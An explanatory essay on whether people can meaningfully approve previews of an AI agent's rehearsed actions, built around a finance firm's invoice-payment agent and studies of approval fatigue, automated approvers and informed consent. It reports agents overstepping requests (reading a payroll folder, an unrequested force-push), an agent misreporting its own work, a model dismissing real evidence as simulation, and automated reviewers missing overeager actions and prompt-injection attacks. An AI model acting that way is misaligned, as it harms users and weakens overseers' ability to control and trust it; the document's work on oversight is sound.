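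Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tool use more realistic using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. One language model simulated the tools, and another saw the real and simulated versions of a session's last turn and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the second model chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services.

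The accounting firm could provide most of this. It has October's recorded replies from the bank and a copy of the ledger, and some banks might offer a connection that shows balances but accepts no orders. The result would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge compared only one turn at a time, while an agent in a long job sees how the replies fit together. Read-only access to real systems also means the rehearsal can expose real secrets, and a rollback can't undo that.

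Rehearsals so realistic that the agent can't recognise them also give it less reason to believe that a real job is real. Mythos 5 dismissed genuine evidence as a sign of a very elaborate simulation, and good simulations make that reasoning more plausible. The firm would be better off with an agent that acts as if every payment were real, whatever it suspects. Anthropic has had some success in training for the underlying habit. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks where the right response was to accept failure and stop. That version showed less biased reasoning, with an average score of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

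## How well do people judge the preview they are asked to approve?

Before the real run, the finance manager reads the preview and accepts or refuses the grant. If a mistake in the rehearsal has got past both the removal tests and the ceiling, only the manager can still catch it. Whether the manager does so depends a good deal on the form of the preview.

### Three previews of the invoice job

Suppose two things went wrong in the November rehearsal. The agent opened the payroll folder while looking for bank details. And one of the twelve invoices was a forgery in the name of Hale Paper, the firm's paper supplier, so the agent paid a fraudster's account. The firm could present this rehearsal in at least three ways:

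| Preview | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Permission list | Read "invoices/november", "ledger" and "hr/2026". Create payments to 12 accounts (numbers attached), up to £5,000 each. Send email to 12 addresses. |
| Step-by-step plan | 1. Read the November invoices. 2. Find the suppliers' bank details in the company's records. 3. Pay the twelve suppliers. 4. Email them that the money is on its way. |
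| Before and after | Unpaid invoices: 12 before, 0 after. Bank balance: £61,300 before, £38,900 after. Hale Paper, account ending 4471: £2,310 paid. (Eleven similar lines.) Emails sent: 12. |

The payroll access is easiest to find in the permission list, if the manager knows that "hr/2026" contains the salaries and that paying suppliers doesn't require it. In the plan, it is covered by the phrase "the company's records", and only someone who knows how the agent searches would think to ask which records. The before-and-after account doesn't include it, because reading a file changes nothing.

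The wrong payee is harder to catch. The list contains the fraudster's account number, but the manager would have to know Hale Paper's real number to notice that it was wrong. The plan has no account numbers. The before-and-after description puts the number next to a familiar name and a plausible amount, which may make it look more trustworthy than it is. With all three, the manager needs a fact that isn't in the preview, such as which account the firm paid in October.

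### Permission lists on phones

Android phones used to show a similar list, of an app's permissions, before the user installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

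Comprehension was also poor. Each person in the online group answered questions about three permissions, and 3% got all three right. In the laboratory, 24% showed competent though imperfect understanding. Permissions are difficult even for specialists. The researchers had already designed their question about the camera permission when they learned that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

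Android users, like those approving the agent's list, saw the permissions before the program ran and had to accept or refuse all of them. But Android's list described general abilities, such as sending text messages, while the agent's list names particular folders and accounts. The finance manager is also responsible for the money and knows the business, so people in a firm probably pay more attention than Android users did. The difficulty Android users had in working out what a permission allowed applies more directly to the agent's list than their inattention does.

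### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. They continued past 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). When Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to visually favour the safe choice, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

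These browser warnings are less like a preview than Android's list is, because the browser has already found a possible problem and the user only has to decide whether to take it seriously. A preview appears for every job, including the harmless ones, and the manager has to find any problem in it. The browser results support adding a specific warning to the preview when software detects something, such as a new bank account, but they don't show that people would notice the account without that warning.

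### What a 93% approval rate means

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than phones or browsers do. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous requests the reviewer misses, and f the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses. Then

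approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d · m.

Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, and one who never looks approves 100%. A third reviewer, who refuses 3% of requests at random, approves 97% and catches almost none of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is therefore a poor guide to m, which the firm needs to know. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its automated approver blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on real tool calls by its staff, and a good human approver should also approve nearly all requests.

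Measuring m requires planting dangerous requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated approver blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

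This is much better evidence of carelessness than the 97%, but it comes from a company testing its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. A finance manager with real money at stake would probably do better.

### What users report

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of all respondents who often approved an action this way ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

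People who knew about the risks didn't seem to review actions more closely. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Since the answers are self-reported, the true rates could be higher.

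In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible while the agent is in the sandbox. But the preview describes a sandbox run and is used to set permissions outside it, so a manager who thinks "this was only a simulation" may approve them too readily.

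### Experiments with planted mistakes

Four other experiments come closer to the manager's task, because people had to judge an agent's plan, actions or results.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene while the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

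In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused each action.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

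In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The participants saw the agent's work presented as a flowchart, as text with citations, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions.

| Experiment | Mistakes people caught | Trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 3–21% distrusted a flawed plan they couldn't edit | Being able to edit didn't make trust more accurate |
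| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 59.6% of unrequested actions, when people approved each action | People felt in control under all three designs tested |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% of hidden defects (28 of 71) | In 79% of the misses, confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with citations, 65% with the checklist | People often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable |

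The rates aren't directly comparable, since some mistakes were much easier to see than others. Even so, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones almost as often as correct ones (79% to 97% of cases, compared with 81% to 97%).

One of the flawed plans shows why errors can be hard to spot. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked fine to anyone who didn't check it against the rule. The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to spot.

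People did somewhat better once they had seen the plan carried out. Their trust in the execution was right in 64% of cases, compared with about 52% if they had trusted every execution. For plans, the average was 50%, no better than trusting every plan. This favours a preview based on a rehearsal over one based on a plan alone. He and colleagues suggest a simulated run before people decide whether to step in, but they didn't test it.

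One case in the study of unrequested actions closely resembles the payroll folder. An assistant helping with a trip budget asked to read the user's recent bank transactions, which the task didn't require. The prompt described this in plain language, and 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action said yes. The same number let it read private messages. So a manager who assumes that the agent has a good reason may still approve a preview that clearly mentions payroll.

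Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than experience with agents. In the programming study, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The comparison included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that the preview should go to someone who knows the suppliers, even if that person has never used an agent.

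### Fewer prompts

One preview per job would replace 38 separate prompts, and the decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that this should help. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a danger.

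The study of unrequested actions tested two ways of asking less often, and neither improved protection:

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model handles some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the last group could set each of four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they felt the rules had already protected them. The comparison is weaker for this group because extra participants joined it later without random assignment.

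Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case removing some brings little benefit. Using fewer prompts makes sense when there would otherwise be dozens, but the manager must still be able to answer the question that remains.

### Highlighted differences and summaries of effects

In the survey of 203 users, people who inspected diffs (displays of the changed lines) were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. This may only be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

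Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more elaborate display on 12 new participants. It combined the agent's record with highlighted evidence, a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be due to chance in so small a study. When participants mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A preview with these additions can therefore save the manager time but also make them more confident in a bad decision.

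The checklist's lead over the flowchart in the earlier experiment is also uncertain, because the two formats came with different questions. Still, it is plausible that people check results better when they have a list of what must be true. For the invoice job, the list could include "every account matches the last payment to the same supplier", and software could fill in the answer from the firm's payment history. The manager would then read that eleven accounts match and Hale Paper's is new. Only that account would be left to question, and the manager wouldn't have to remember any earlier account numbers.

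A visible mistake can also make people more alert, but the effect may not last. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. A firm could occasionally plant a false account in a preview, as long as the software always blocks the planted payment. This might keep the manager alert, and it would give the firm an estimate of m.

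### Summaries written by the agent

A preview written by the agent itself would probably be clear, but it would add claims that somebody has to check against the trace. A sentence such as "I paid the twelve suppliers at their usual accounts" is also easier to believe than a column of account numbers. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed it, although the basket contained only two.

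A checklist doesn't solve this if the agent's own report determines which items are ticked. In the experiments with checklists, the display marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if the record was wrong. A forged invoice makes the problem worse, because the agent may repeat the forger's explanation in good faith and write that Hale Paper has changed banks.

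Anthropic keeps such explanations from its automated approver, which is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own text or the tools' output. When Anthropic included both, the approver did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. People may be just as easy to persuade. So it is safer for ordinary software to build the preview from the trace, as Caper does with the effects report for its approver, and to show any comment by the agent separately. If the manager wants to know why Hale Paper's account has changed, the best way to find out is to call Hale Paper on the telephone number the firm already had.

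## Does approving a preview one cannot judge count as consent?

Suppose the finance manager doesn't call Hale Paper, sees twelve familiar names and plausible amounts, and clicks "approve". On Wednesday the agent pays £2,310 to the fraudster and opens the salary file again. The log records that an authorised person accepted the grant, and the company that sold the agent could argue that the firm therefore agreed to everything that happened.

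Whether such approval counts as consent depends on what makes consent valid, a question philosophers have studied mostly in medicine. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) defines valid consent as consent that releases somebody from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to operate on a patient. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Consent can be an autonomous authorisation, given intentionally, with substantial understanding and largely free of control by others. It can also be an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. The log entry proves that the manager followed the rules, but it is not evidence that the manager understood what they approved.

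### The usual conditions

Bioethicists often divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. Beauchamp and Faden don't think this list defines consent, but it is useful for checking a particular case.

Disclosure has to cover whatever a reasonable person would need in order to decide. All three previews of the invoice job fell short because none showed that Hale Paper's account was new.

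The manager understood that the agent would pay Hale Paper. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to the action's consequences or to closely related descriptions. On this view, the manager consented to paying Hale Paper but not to paying a fraudster, although the same click released the money.

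Nobody threatened the manager, so the approval was voluntary in the strict sense. But the manager had poor options if the whole grant had to be accepted or refused while twelve suppliers waited for their money. Letting the manager strike out single lines, such as the payroll folder, would improve those options and would take little effort.

Competence means the capacity to understand and decide. The manager has it, but other people can impair it. Dougherty describes a doctor who gives a patient a sedative that dulls concern about risks. The patient then accepts the doctor's proposal because of the drug, so the consent is invalid. Software that asks for fifty approvals in a row and then relies on the fifty-first does something similar but less drastic.

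Finally, the manager has to know that the click gives permission. Even doctors have been unclear about this. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the treatment. A manager may similarly take a "Continue" button under a preview to mean "I have finished reading".

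By these standards, the manager authorised the eleven genuine payments but not the one to the fraudster. Whether the manager authorised reading the salary file depends on which preview the manager approved, because the permission list named the folder, while the plan mentioned only "the company's records".

### Why more information may not help

Making a preview fuller tends not to help people judge it, for a reason Nissenbaum (2011) gives in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. A website privacy policy that lists every flow of data and every exception is too long for people to read or understand, while a short, plain one leaves out details that matter, such as which business partners receive the data. She calls this the transparency paradox. For the invoice job, the complete version is a trace of 38 tool calls, and the readable one is "pay the twelve suppliers".

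O'Neill likewise doubts that more fine print would help, because people have limited time and understanding, and consent obtained by overwhelming them justifies nothing. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, add that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better.

The paradox is less severe for invoices than for online advertising, where the data flows are complicated and keep changing. Nissenbaum allows for rare exceptions, and a narrow, repetitive job may be one. The firm knows which facts about a payment matter, so a short checklist can cover them. For a request like "tidy up this project", nobody knows beforehand which details will matter, so the paradox applies in full.

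### The comparison with surgery

Few patients could assess a plan for heart surgery, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes their consent invalid. By the same reasoning, it seems a finance manager can consent to twelve payments without being able to judge the preview.

Some philosophers defend such consent. Dougherty cites Gopal Sreenivasan's view that participants in medical research need to understand only what consenting means and a basic description of what they will undergo. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but the consent is valid even if the participant doesn't understand it. On this view, many hasty approvals would be valid. But a patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee hasn't agreed to one on the right. Likewise, the approval in the Hale Paper case wouldn't be valid, because the basic description was false.

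Nissenbaum argues that patients sign the consent form because they trust the system around the surgeon, and that the form itself contributes little to their consent. The table compares the main supports for a patient's consent, including the legal ones, with what the manager has.

| Support | The patient | The finance manager |
|---|---|---|
| Tested competence | Surgeons train for years and need certification | The model has test scores, and the agent has rehearsed the job with a mock bank |
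| Professional duties | Codes of conduct and oversight by other doctors | None that bind the agent, though its vendor has duties under contract and law |
| Liability | Treatment without informed consent can count as negligence or battery | The agent can't pay damages, and the vendor's contract may limit what it owes |
| Right to withdraw | The patient can change their mind before the operation | The manager can stop the run but may not get a payment back |

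Withdrawing consent can also fail in ways that have no parallel in surgery. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a user revokes consent partway through a job, another agent may keep working. If the accounting agent has handed the emails to a second agent, they may still go out after the user stops the first.

The manager has some advantages over the patient, though. Finance managers know more about invoices than most patients know about surgery, and software can hold the agent to fixed limits. The stakes are also lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a sliding scale, on which consent must be more robust when the intervention is riskier or more private, or when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest or less supervision. On this scale, access to everybody's salary requires much more robust consent than a £40 bill for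 envelopes, which requires very little.

The surgery comparison shows that people can consent without expertise if something else makes their trust reasonable. Agents have little such support so far, and Nissenbaum thinks it may take decades to develop for online services. But a firm can supply part of it now. O'Neill asks for simple ways for people to check that what they consented to is what happened. The manager could compare the bank statement with the approved preview each month or, better, have a colleague do it.

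### People who approved nothing

The manager's approval affects people who never saw the preview. The payroll folder contains employees' salaries, and the ledger contains suppliers' bank details. On Dougherty's account, people have authority over a personal domain that includes their person and property. The manager can waive the firm's objections to what the agent does, but can't waive an employee's claim to confidentiality. Approving the payment to the fraudster also doesn't settle the debt to Hale Paper, which will normally still expect its £2,310.

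O'Neill discusses a similar problem with genetic tests. A young person's positive test for Huntington's disease, which is inherited, may show that a parent with no symptoms yet will develop it too. The parent hasn't consented to being tested and may have chosen not to know. But if all relatives had to agree, any of them could stop a person from learning about their own health.

Asking every employee and supplier before each run would be just as unworkable, and an employee could then delay payment of the paper bill. In most of these cases, whether the firm's conduct is acceptable doesn't depend on their consent. Hale Paper gave the firm its bank details so that the firm could pay it. A clerk or an agent may use them for that, but neither may send them to Acme, even if the manager approved it. The firm's duties to other people therefore belong in the ceiling, where approving a preview cannot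 remove them.

### Approval by another model

A user can also delegate approval to a second model, as with the Auto-review option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people faced 3 interruptions instead of 720.

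The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also covered destructive deletions and tampering with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. They warn that the system doesn't guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands.

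Anthropic reports that the automated approver in Claude Code's auto mode misses 17% of real overeager actions. The sample had only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. At a 17% miss rate, an agent that attempts ten such actions has an 84% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.83¹⁰), assuming the misses are independent.

A user who switches on such a reviewer is like a patient who would rather let the doctor decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor unlimited discretion, but an arrangement the patient can end at any time is fairly easy to accept. A Codex user can switch Auto-review off again, so the delegation itself seems valid. If the user also knows roughly how often the reviewer is wrong, they have accepted the risk of its mistakes.

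That doesn't mean the user authorised each mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) but hadn't mentioned a force-push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. Because the approver was wrong about whether the user had consented, treating its verdict as the user's consent would be circular.

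Many users also never chose the reviewer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026, with a notice to users who hadn't set a preference. One could call this presumed consent, though critics of that idea discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that failing to opt out isn't agreeing. It is more defensible to claim that most users would agree if asked. That may well be true, and it would make auto mode a sensible default, but it wouldn't show that any particular user consented.

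The default may still protect people better than their own approvals. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Consent is also required partly because the decision belongs to the person affected, not only for protection, and that person may know things the reviewer doesn't, such as that the firm is disputing a bill. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

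Delegating approval doesn't have to expand what the agent may do. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same whoever reviews the request. A firm that let a model approve the November grant should likewise keep the grant's ceiling unchanged.

### The action shown and the action performed

Even a careful approval covers only what the approver saw. If the preview shows one account and the agent pays another, the manager's consent does not cover that payment. Weng calls the requirement that the agent do what was approved "consent integrity" in "What you approve is what executes" (2026), a paper cited by *I-HITL* (2026).

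*PerMIT* (2026), which describes a system for protecting agents' memories, counts a sensitive action as authorised only if the user typed each value in it or accepted exactly that value for that tool. Zhang and colleagues tested their system, EffectMatch, by having it check a change that marked an invoice as paid, then substituting one that marked it as cancelled. The full system rejected the substitute in all 20 trials. When they removed the check that ties the decision to one particular result, the system accepted the substitute every time.

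Even without an attack, a preview can show a manager less than the grant permits. The before-and-after preview shows £2,310 going to Hale Paper, but the grant allows up to £5,000 to that account. A manager who sees only the rehearsed actions would approve payments they have not seen. The preview therefore has to display the grant's limits next to the recorded actions.

Matching each value isn't always enough. *PerMIT* concedes that an agent may combine values the user approved separately in a way nobody has reviewed. The manager might approve Acme's account for one bill and the sum of £4,180 for another, and the agent might then pay £4,180 to Acme. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses harmful combinations of permitted actions, and proposes that the approval request describe what the next action would do, given the earlier ones. Before the agent emails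 Acme, for example, the manager might read "this will give Acme the other suppliers' prices".

### When an approval should end

An approval can also outlast the situation that justified it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that keep earlier approvals to avoid asking again. It finds that a permission the user gave for good reasons in one task can later let a harmful action through in another, where the agent would otherwise have had to ask. Even a permission that was as narrow as possible when the user gave it may be far too broad a week later.

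According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Approval to pay the invoices should normally end when the twelfth payment has gone through, but sometimes it should end earlier. In EffectMatch, blocking a supplier cancels any approval to pay it. If the purchasing department discovers the forgery on Tuesday and blocks the false account, Wednesday's payment should fail even though the manager approved it on Monday. Otherwise, someone in purchasing would have to remember that the approval exists and cancel it.

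### Real consent, transferred blame or accepted risk

If a manager knows the suppliers, sees that one account is new, and checks it before approving the payment, the manager has fully consented. This is realistic for small, familiar jobs. Defenders of approval are also right that people don't need to understand every detail, and that a manager who ignores a clear warning can't blame the preview.

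Sceptics see the approval click mainly as a way to shift blame from whoever built or deployed the agent to the user. The poor detection rates in the experiments with planted mistakes give them a good case. But approval doesn't always clear the vendor. Dougherty argues that if someone fails in a duty to help another person decide, and that failure explains the decision, they can't use the decision to justify what they did. So a vendor whose preview described the payroll folder only as "the company's records" couldn't rely on the manager's approval. Recording who approved what is still reasonable, since somebody has to answer for the payments, but the record doesn't show whether the approver had a fair chance to notice the problem.

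An approval can also be consent to a bounded risk, which seems to best describe what most managers could honestly give. The November invoices come to £22,400. The grant allows up to £5,000 to each of twelve accounts, so even if each account could be paid only once, the agent could spend £60,000 of the £61,300 in the bank. If the firm adds a total limit of £25,000 and the preview states it, the manager can decide whether to risk that much without being able to tell which account is false.

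This works for money because the software can enforce the limit and the money belongs to the firm. It works badly for the salary file because the harm has no obvious maximum and falls on the employees. It also needs an actual limit, which an error rate doesn't provide. A user who knows that a reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions still doesn't know whether the next miss will delete a scratch file or the customer database.
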